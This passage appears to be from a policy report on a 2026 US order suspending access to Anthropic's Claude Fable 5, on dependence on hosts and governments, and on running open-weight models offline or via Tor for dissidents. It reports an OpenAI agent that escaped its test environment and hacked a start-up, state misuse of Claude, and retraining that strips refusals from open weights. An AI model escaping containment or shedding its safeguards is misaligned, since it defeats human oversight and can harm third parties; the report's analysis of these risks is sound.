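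Business customers were even harder to sort. A company may build a model into its sales software or programming tools, or let an automated agent call it, and all of these requests reach Anthropic through one company account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that some of these integrations adopt the newest model automatically. A firm in Ohio could have sent a Canadian employee's question to Fable 5 without anyone at the firm choosing to use that model.

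Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and at that scale even a good nationality check would have failed. A check with 99% accuracy would misclassify a million of every 100 million users. Anthropic risked criminal penalties for each foreigner it let in by mistake, but only a lost subscription for each American it shut out. A provider facing those risks will exclude too many people, even when it has more than 90 minutes.

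The immediate harm to dissidents was probably small. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so someone drafting an appeal for a detained colleague could continue with a slightly weaker model. But the government could use the same procedure to switch off more models just as quickly.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed off. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he withdrew the requirement for both models.

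In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

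The restored product has a new filter that stops the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, which is more than most filters do. Since the launch, Anthropic had also required that Fable 5 customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. That is a reasonable security measure, but it means someone could demand or steal a month of conversations.

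OpenAI faced similar pressure without receiving an order. It first released its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Kessler told Congress the next month that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A request like this leaves users with even less to challenge than Lutnick's letter did.

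### Whether a chat counts as an export

The order depended on the claim that Anthropic exports a model when a foreigner uses it. That claim is weak, because someone who chats with Fable 5 never receives its weights. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none.

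The government could reply that a rival can copy a model by training its own on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this risk should not make a chat an export, because a similar risk does not make compiled software one. Under existing rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code counts as an export, but giving them the compiled version that a computer runs does not, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

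Rozenshtein, who finds the legal framework plausible on its face, considers a different argument. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps build an attack tool could itself be controlled technology. On that theory, the government could restrict dangerous answers, but it would need a further argument, such as the weakness of Anthropic's filters, to restrict help with a petition or a translation.

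Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, before the court had decided the case.

In November BIS took a more conventional route to control remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that data centres now need a licence for such chips if they use them to provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule is public, and because it applies to hardware, it avoids the question of whether a model's answer is an export.

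### Earlier withdrawals by hosts

Hosts had cut off customers before, with much less formality. In late November 2010 WikiLeaks began to release leaked American diplomatic cables and moved its site to Amazon's servers to withstand a flood of hostile traffic. Staff of Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon, and it dropped the site on 1 December. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason and cited its terms of service, which required customers to hold the rights to what they published.

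Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler on 10 January 2021, four days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol. Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence and concluded that the company could not moderate its users. Parler sued, but a federal judge declined to order Amazon to resume hosting it.

The facts of the third case are disputed. The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025, and the Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. Both statements could be true, since an official can lose an account while the institution keeps its contract. It is unclear from them whether Microsoft or the court disconnected Khan.

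| Who lost service | Pressure on the host | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | A senator's inquiry, with no order | Moved to European servers within about a day; volunteers set up more than 1,000 copies |
| Parler, 2021 | Public anger after the Capitol attack | Returned after about five weeks with a smaller American host |
| The court's prosecutor, 2025 | US sanctions | Moved to Proton, a Swiss email service |
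| Fable 5 users, 2026 | A formal order to the provider | Used an older model or a competitor's until July |

WikiLeaks recovered fastest because anyone could copy its files, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could put up another copy of Fable 5. The court could change suppliers, and later that year it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German alternative. Switching is slow even for an institution with its own technical staff. An individual dissident can prepare only by keeping copies of important chats and an account with a second provider.

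### Counting companies and governments

A second provider helps less if both answer to the same government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest hosted models, and a short list of companies supplies the rest of what they need:

| Layer | Main companies | Home state |
|---|---|---|
| Leading hosted models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | United States |
| Clouds that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave, Cerebras | United States |
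| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Manufacture of most advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |

Ten of these 12 companies are American. Taiwan and the Netherlands could delay the supply of new chips, but neither could switch off a model that is already running. Anthropic offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all three of which are also on OpenAI's list of hosts.

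A small calculation shows why the number of governments matters more than the number of companies. Suppose that each provider has a chance *p* of failing a user in a given year for reasons of its own, such as a closed account, and that the home state has a chance *g* of cutting off all its providers at once. With *n* providers under one government, the chance of losing them all is

*g* + (1 − *g*)*pⁿ*

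If each provider has a 5% chance of failing separately (*p*) and a government has a 2% chance of shutting off all the providers under it (*g*), a user with three American providers has about a 2.01% chance of losing access to all of them. With six, the chance is 2.00%, so the extra three accounts barely help. Adding one provider under an unrelated government with the same risks reduces the chance to about 0.14%. These probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the shared risk is larger than the chance that every provider fails separately.

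Users have few such alternatives. Mistral is French, and several capable providers are Chinese, but Chinese chatbots usually refuse the political requests that a dissident most needs a backup for.

### European and Chinese powers

The European Commission, like Washington, claims control over which models people can use. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to an August 2026 report in The Next Web. The AI Act allows the Commission to discuss a risk with the provider first and to make the provider's promises binding, and a provider can challenge its decisions in court. A restriction would apply only in the EU, so an exile in Warsaw might lose access to a model that a critic in Minsk would still have.

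China is considering export controls of its own. In July 2026, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) cited a Reuters report that officials had met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to the country's leading models. The commerce ministry's draft, published on 16 October, is milder than the report suggested. It lists 23 AI technologies and would require a licence to deploy restricted models overseas. But it would exempt access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, as well as technology already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). New open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

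| | US order, June 2026 | EU AI Act | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Foreign nationals everywhere | The EU market | Exports from China |
| Using a hosted model from abroad | Needed a licence | No effect outside the EU | Exempt |
| Form | Private letter to one company | Published law | Published draft |

The Chinese draft is therefore more permissive toward chatbot users than the American order was. It leaves foreigners free to chat with Chinese models and mainly regulates who may run them. China has less need to restrict foreign users because its own rules already govern those models' answers.

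### Who pays for circumvention tools

Many free circumvention tools depend on the United States for both servers and money. American hosts had already exposed the dependence on servers when they ended domain fronting. The Open Technology Fund (OTF), a non-profit in Washington, distributes money that Congress sets aside for internet freedom, $43.5 million in fiscal 2025. It helped finance Signal's early development, has supported Tor and Psiphon, and pays part of the running costs of free VPNs. OTF's president, Laura Cunningham, told Reuters in September 2024 that the fund had supported around nine million VPN users a month for a decade, and that the number had since more than quadrupled, mainly because of demand in Russia and Iran.

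On 14 March 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order to shrink the US Agency for Global Media, which passes federal money to the Open Technology Fund (OTF). The next day, the agency terminated OTF's grant. OTF sued on 20 March, and the agency soon withdrew the termination.

Even a short interruption in funding can hurt VPNs, because they pay for servers by the month. At an assumed cost of five cents per user per month, 40 million users would cost $24 million a year, more than half of OTF's budget. A free VPN that loses such support has to limit each user's data, turn people away or go into debt. Its users may not know why, since a shortage of servers feels much like slowing by the censor. That also makes it hard to establish how many people lost a connection because of the 2025 cuts.

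OTF's funding remains uncertain. For 2026, the administration requested only enough money to close the agency, but Congress continued to fund it. OTF depends on Congress to approve money each year and on the agency's willingness to pay it out.

Some tools are less exposed to US funding cuts. The US government supplied about 35% of Tor's revenue in the year to June 2024, so losing that money would hurt Tor but probably not shut it down. Volunteers lend Snowflake their own connections at no cost to Tor. China's commercial "airports" (paid proxy services) are funded by their customers, so US budget cuts can't close them. The end of public funding would therefore most affect people who can't afford a subscription.

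### The security case for a switch

Governments have a serious reason to want control over hosted models. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software can help an attacker as readily as a defender. Public rule-making takes months, but a provider can withdraw a hosted model in an evening. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The danger can also come from the models themselves. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment in July 2026 and hacked a technology start-up.

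Restricting access could also protect dissidents, since states hack their critics. The attack on Gmail that led Google to stop censoring its Chinese search engine targeted human rights activists. A military intelligence agency with a stronger model could expose more people than access to a banned chatbot would help. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

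The case for a rule based on nationality is much weaker. A foreign intelligence service can get an American account through a relay or a stolen identity, while a student in Nairobi cannot easily do so. If Anthropic is right that Kimi K2.7 could produce the same exploit, the order did not stop anyone determined to get that ability.

Officials might also use such a power to punish a company. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Trump administration designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. In late August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).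 Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record of its reasons "slim". However, another court, a divided appeals panel in Washington, allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

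Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. None of this proves that the order was a reprisal, but a company that can't tell whether officials are judging its model or its politics may become more cautious about both.

### Proposed limits

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick questions that amount to an outline of a fair procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and who could restore access and by what criteria.

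Several proposals would put such a power into law, but they differ in how easy it would be to use. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would let a judge halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The government would have fallen far short of that threshold on Anthropic's account of the June flaw, but might have met it if Sacks's description were accurate.

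Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that Anthropic's draft bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, and prefers a stricter bill already before Congress, the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of the draft. Hashim's objection has merit because a court that must wait for an imminent catastrophe may act too late. Lowering that threshold would be safer if the first order were brief and the government had to justify any extension to a judge.

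The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would instead let the federal cybersecurity agency order leading AI companies to build in ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to CyberScoop. Lieu also signed the June letter to Lutnick, and the two positions are compatible if the switch comes with the standards the letter asked for.

Users have little part in this debate, which mostly concerns the government and the provider. Spencer Fane points out that customers had no notice of the June order and no say in how it ended. Lawmakers could require the government to try blocking the dangerous function before it removes the whole model, which is close to what Anthropic's new filter eventually did. Lawmakers could also require providers to let users, such as newsrooms in exile, retrieve their stored work after a shutdown.

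## Running models without a central host

Once someone has copied an open-weight model to a laptop, it runs without an account or an internet connection, and no provider or government can switch it off remotely. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes these models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the information about training data that the formal definition of open source requires. People can therefore run and change these models but can't check which texts shaped the answers.

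A question typed into a local model never crosses the country's network border or reaches a provider that could check the user's account or record the question. But users need their own computer with enough memory to run the model.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory a model takes up, in bytes, is roughly

*M* = *P* × *b* / 8 + *W*

where *P* is the number of parameters, *b* is the number of bits that store each one, and *W* is working memory, which mostly holds the conversation so far. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding them to 4 bits, known as quantisation, cuts the memory for the weights by three-quarters and makes the answers slightly worse.

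At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 8 billion × 4 / 8 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 GB, for its weights. It also needs working memory, which varies with the design. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model from Meta, needs about 1 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens, for a total of about 5 GB. At the same precision, a model with one trillion parameters needs 500 GB for its weights alone.

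Real files are somewhat larger, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and usually keep some parameters at higher precision. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so the formula gives 550 GB. The 4-bit download is 626 GB, according to TrustList's *Ergo*.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Most of the model is divided into blocks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). This reduces computation but not memory use. All 1.4 TB of the model's 4-bit weights have to be ready, because the next token may need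 different experts and the router doesn't choose them until it reaches that token.

A computer could leave the experts on its disk and fetch them when needed, but this is very slow. At 4 bits, 104 billion parameters take up 52 GB. A disk that reads 5 GB per second would need about ten seconds per token, or less if neighbouring tokens shared experts. At ten seconds per token, a 300-token answer would take about 50 minutes.

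### What each size can do

Phones can hold only small models. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, but that model does a single job. A general chatbot on a phone with 8 GB of memory might have 4 billion parameters, which take up 2 GB. It can translate or rephrase a paragraph, but users shouldn't trust it for facts.

Laptops can do much more. *Survival LLM*, a free assistant that works offline, chooses a model to fit the computer's memory. Its makers tested the models on 22 questions about blackouts and first aid and graded the answers blind:

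| Computer | Model | Download | Right answers (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac or PC, 16–31 GB of memory | IBM Granite 4.2 8B | 6 GB | 14 |
| Windows PC, 32 GB or more | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 25 GB | 19 |
| Mac, 32–96 GB | Alibaba Qwen3.8 27B | 18 GB | 21 |
| Mac, 128 GB or more | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super | 80 GB | 21 |

With so few questions, the difference between 19 and 21 could be luck. The drop to 14 is less likely to be, and the model most people could run got more than a third of these emergencies wrong. All four models could look things up in an offline library and might do worse without one. In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, the programmer Sagrista Selles was far more enthusiastic about the latest models for consumer hardware than about earlier ones, which Sagrista Selles had found good but not very productive for everyday work.

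A small organisation can run one of the largest models if it has the money. According to Alpha Insights, Alex Cheema ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 on two linked Mac Studio desktops with 512 GB of memory each. It produced 24 tokens per second, about four times as fast as most people read. The machines cost about $9,500 each when Apple launched them in 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least three of them. A newsroom could keep such a server on site and let its staff connect over the office Wi-Fi, with no outside connection, but a police raid would then stop everyone's work at once.

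### The gap to hosted models

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time since a publicly available hosted model first reached each open model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

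Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap.

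The gap also varies with the length of the task. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and its competitors, mostly from tests that it ran itself:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA) | 89.0 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 84.4 |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 70.2 |
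| Very long software tasks (Amazon's own test) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 72.6 |

Mistral Large 4, a French model with a trillion parameters, comes close to Claude Opus 4.8 on the programming test DeepSWE, where Opus 4.8, a hosted model of the previous generation, scored 60.1. Amazon's figures may understate Mistral Large 4's performance. On another programming test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Amazon measured 30.1%, while Mistral reports 28% for its earlier preview and 41% for the weights it released in late October. Amazon may have tested the preview or set up the test differently.

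Drafting an appeal, summarising a law or translating testimony is closer to the professional tasks than to the very long ones, and on professional tasks the open models are level with the closed ones. But all three open models need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so a dissident with an ordinary laptop is much further behind than these scores suggest.

### Getting a model into a country that is offline

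People have to get a model before they need it. *Survival LLM* takes between 20 minutes and two and a half hours to set up, and nearly all of that is download time, so the two hours' warning that Iranians had in January 2026 might not have been enough. Downloading the 6 GB model at the black-market prices of the spring shutdown would have cost roughly $18 to $30.

After the connection fails, people can still pass copies of a model by hand from one household to the next. A 6 GB model fits on the cheapest memory card. The 4-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a 2 TB drive, which is also small enough to carry in a pocket.

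Satellite television can reach many households at once. Toosheh, a service of the American non-profit NetFreedom Pioneers, broadcasts encrypted files on a television channel. The Star's *How Iranians are communicating through internet blackout* (2026) explains that viewers record the channel onto a USB stick in their set-top box, then decrypt the files with an app on a phone or computer. NetFreedom Pioneers estimates that Toosheh had about three million active users in Iran in 2025, but its estimate for the period after the January shutdown ranges from thousands to hundreds of thousands. A satellite dish sends nothing back when it receives a broadcast, so the network has no record of who watched.

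Broadcasting suits small models. If a channel carried 2 megabits per second, a 6 GB file would take under seven hours to send, while Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 65 days.

A model file copied from a stranger could have been doctored to give altered answers or install spyware. Some models come with program code as well as numbers, and following the loading instructions on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page makes the user's software trust and run that code. Users can detect any change to a file by comparing its checksum, a short number computed from the file, with the correct value, but only if they get that value through a channel they trust.

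### Whether anyone used offline AI in the shutdowns

There is almost no evidence that offline models helped people during Iran's shutdowns. AI-Radar's *Internet Blackout in Iran and Local Alternatives*, an unsigned article written after more than 400 hours of restrictions, recommends Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B as a source of information but does not mention anyone who ran them. Filterwatch's joint report describes a local "Helper Community" that formed to resist the January shutdown. Such a group could plausibly have shared models, but that is a guess. Russians have had less reason to prepare, since their wired connections often stayed up.

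Iran may also be able to stop local models by cutting the electricity, since a laptop running a model at full power may empty its battery within a few hours. On 30 September 2026 a deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink became widespread, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026) calls this statement unusually direct. But a nationwide power cut would hurt the state far more than an internet shutdown does, so the threat may be mainly a warning to people who buy satellite terminals.

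### Old knowledge and censored weights

A model's training text contains nothing about events after its developer collected it. An offline model can't search for last week's arrests or a new law, and it may give made-up answers about them. Users can partly fix this by supplying the model with recent documents. *Survival LLM* comes with about 930,000 Wikipedia articles and shows the passage behind each answer. A service such as Toosheh could send out recent news for a local model to summarise or translate.

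Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A downloaded copy runs without the Chinese chatbot's filters but still refuses what it was trained to refuse. These refusals matter most for questions about China, so an Iranian who asks Qwen about Iran may notice little effect.

Anyone with enough computing power can retrain the weights. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 subjects that China censors, and published the result as R1 1776. Perplexity reported that the new model no longer evaded such questions and that its scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. That version resisted censorship at full precision, but after quantisation it gave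 refusals that matched the Chinese government's line. This is a problem for dissidents, most of whom can only run a quantised copy.

Choosing another developer's model is simpler. Three of the four models that *Survival LLM* uses are American. Mistral says it trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Western models also sometimes refuse political requests, as the Oversight Board found, but a user who has downloaded the weights can try to train those refusals out too.

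### A seized laptop

A local model generates no network traffic for the police to notice. This is an advantage in a country like wartime Iran, where just going online could get people prosecuted for collaborating with the enemy, according to Index on Censorship's *Offline by decree* (2026).

Running a model locally shifts the risk of exposure from a company's servers to the user's device. Many chat programs save every conversation by default, so police who seize a laptop may find drafts and names that they would otherwise have to request from a company abroad. Encrypting the disk helps if the laptop is off and its owner can withhold the password, but an owner in custody may be unable to. Turning off the history before the first question is safer than deleting it afterwards, because deleted files can sometimes be recovered.

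A model file probably attracts little suspicion, since students and programmers keep the same files. A version with "uncensored" in its name would be harder to explain, as would banned articles saved for use with the model.

### Whether developers will keep publishing weights

A downloaded model becomes outdated. Downloadable models are now several months behind hosted ones, and if developers stopped releasing weights, that gap would grow for as long as hosted models kept improving.

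Dissidents have no influence over whether companies keep releasing open models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because training them is expensive and only revenue can fund more of it. Moonshot, Mistral and Amazon each release their largest model under a licence they wrote themselves, and each could choose different terms for the next one.

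Governments also influence the release of open weights. Mistral held back the weights of Large 4 for about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities. Mozilla notes that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one. Every 2026 model in Lambert's timeline of key releases, from GLM-5 in February to GLM-5.3 in August, is Chinese, and China's draft export rules would give the state a formal role in new releases. Ergo and Large 4, released later in the year, make it less likely that a single government could end the supply of open weights.

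### Many hosts, volunteers and sealed hardware

Most people can't afford a machine that can run a trillion-parameter model, so someone else has to run it for them. Because the weights are public, that doesn't have to be a single company.

Any cloud company can serve an open-weight model. If one host closes an account, the user can move to another and get the same model, which nobody can do with Claude or ChatGPT. Using hosts in different countries also protects against an order like the one that switched off Fable 5. Some models are harder to move between hosts. Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, according to TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

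Prices are low enough for an exile group to offer free access to a model. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens for Ergo and $3 per million output tokens. An exchange of 500 tokens each way costs a fifth of a cent, so the group could give away 10,000 exchanges for $20 if its host allowed this. Users would still need a way to reach the service from across the border, and the host could read everything they wrote.

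A group can also offer its model as an onion service, a server that people reach only through Tor. Neither side learns the other's IP address, and the traffic never passes through the public exit relays that commercial providers often block. Tor's delays matter little for short texts. But the censor can still block Tor, and users who type their own names still reveal their identity to the host.

Petals, which Borzunov and colleagues presented in 2022, splits a model among volunteers' graphics cards. Each volunteer's card holds a few of the model's layers, runs them and passes the result to the next. No company can shut down such a network. It is slow because generating each token requires a pass through the whole chain. The first version produced about one token per second with a model of 176 billion parameters.

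Splitting a model across volunteers' computers becomes more fragile as models grow. Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill at least 59 graphics cards with 24 GB each. If each card belonged to a different volunteer who was online 99% of the time and had no substitute, all 59 would be online at once only 55% of the time. Volunteers who hold the first layers may be able to reconstruct the user's text, and any volunteer can corrupt an answer. This asks much more of strangers than Snowflake does, since people who lend it a connection need only a browser and never see what users write.

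**Attested private inference.** Special processors can stop a host from reading the questions it answers:

1. The host starts the model in a protected part of the processor, where the chip encrypts the memory.
2. The chip measures the software that is running and signs the measurement with a key from its manufacturer.
3. The user's app checks the signature and compares the measurement with the published software.
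4. If they match, the app encrypts the question so that only the protected part can decrypt it.

The measurement can cover the weights too, which would expose the model-swapping that auditors found at Chinese relays. Apple has used a similar design for some of its AI features since 2024, and Moxie Marlinspike, who led Signal's development, later built a chatbot called Confer on the same principle. The protection depends on a trustworthy chip manufacturer and on nobody tampering with the machine. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access to the server could extract such keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A data centre in a censoring state, or in a neighbouring country friendly to it, is therefore the wrong place for the server.

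| Design | Control points it removes | Control points it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Own phone, laptop or office server | Border, account, host | The device, electricity, the supply of new models |
| Many hosts abroad | A single provider or home state | Border; each host reads the text |
| Onion service | The host's view of the user's address | Border, if the censor blocks Tor; the host reads the text |
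| Pooled volunteers | Any single host | Border; some volunteers may read or alter the text |
| Attested inference | The host's view of the text | Border, account, and a home state that can shut the host down |

Only a model on the user's own equipment works in a full internet shutdown. When the internet is up, an exile group could combine several other approaches by offering an open-weight model on attested hardware through Tor. Tor would hide the user's address from the host, and the attested hardware would hide what they write.

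### The dispute over open release

The features that protect dissidents who run a model on their own hardware also protect everyone else who does so, including their government. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* draws on a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described Iranian users who had used Claude for domestic surveillance and malware. Anthropic could detect them and close their accounts because Claude runs on servers it controls, but nobody would have seen the same work on a downloaded model. A weapons team in Houthi-held Yemen had also used Claude to build an offline toolkit that would keep working if Anthropic cut off the team's access.

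Open models are now good enough for running them without a central host to matter. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the same model level with the best hosted models of half a year earlier.

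Developers reply that they can make the weights safer before publishing them. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests. Refusals are a weak safeguard in a model that people can retrain, because the method that removed Chinese censorship from DeepSeek-R1 can also remove refusals. It is hard to see how a developer could let people remove censorship but stop them from removing refusals.

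A better reply is that a ban on open models would hurt individuals more than governments, since a state agency could still train its own model while a lawyer in Minsk could not. In the months before an open model matches a hosted one, defenders can also use the hosted model to find and fix weaknesses.

That reply is strong for small models and weaker for the largest. A model of 8 to 30 billion parameters can translate, summarise and draft on a laptop. That covers much of what a dissident needs and adds little to what a security service can already do. Models with trillions of parameters are more dangerous, and few dissidents can run them at home. Testing only the largest models before release, as Mistral did for three weeks, would therefore do dissidents little harm. A permanent ban on them would do more, because it would also deprive the independent hosts abroad of the best models, and because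 developers often use large models to train small ones.
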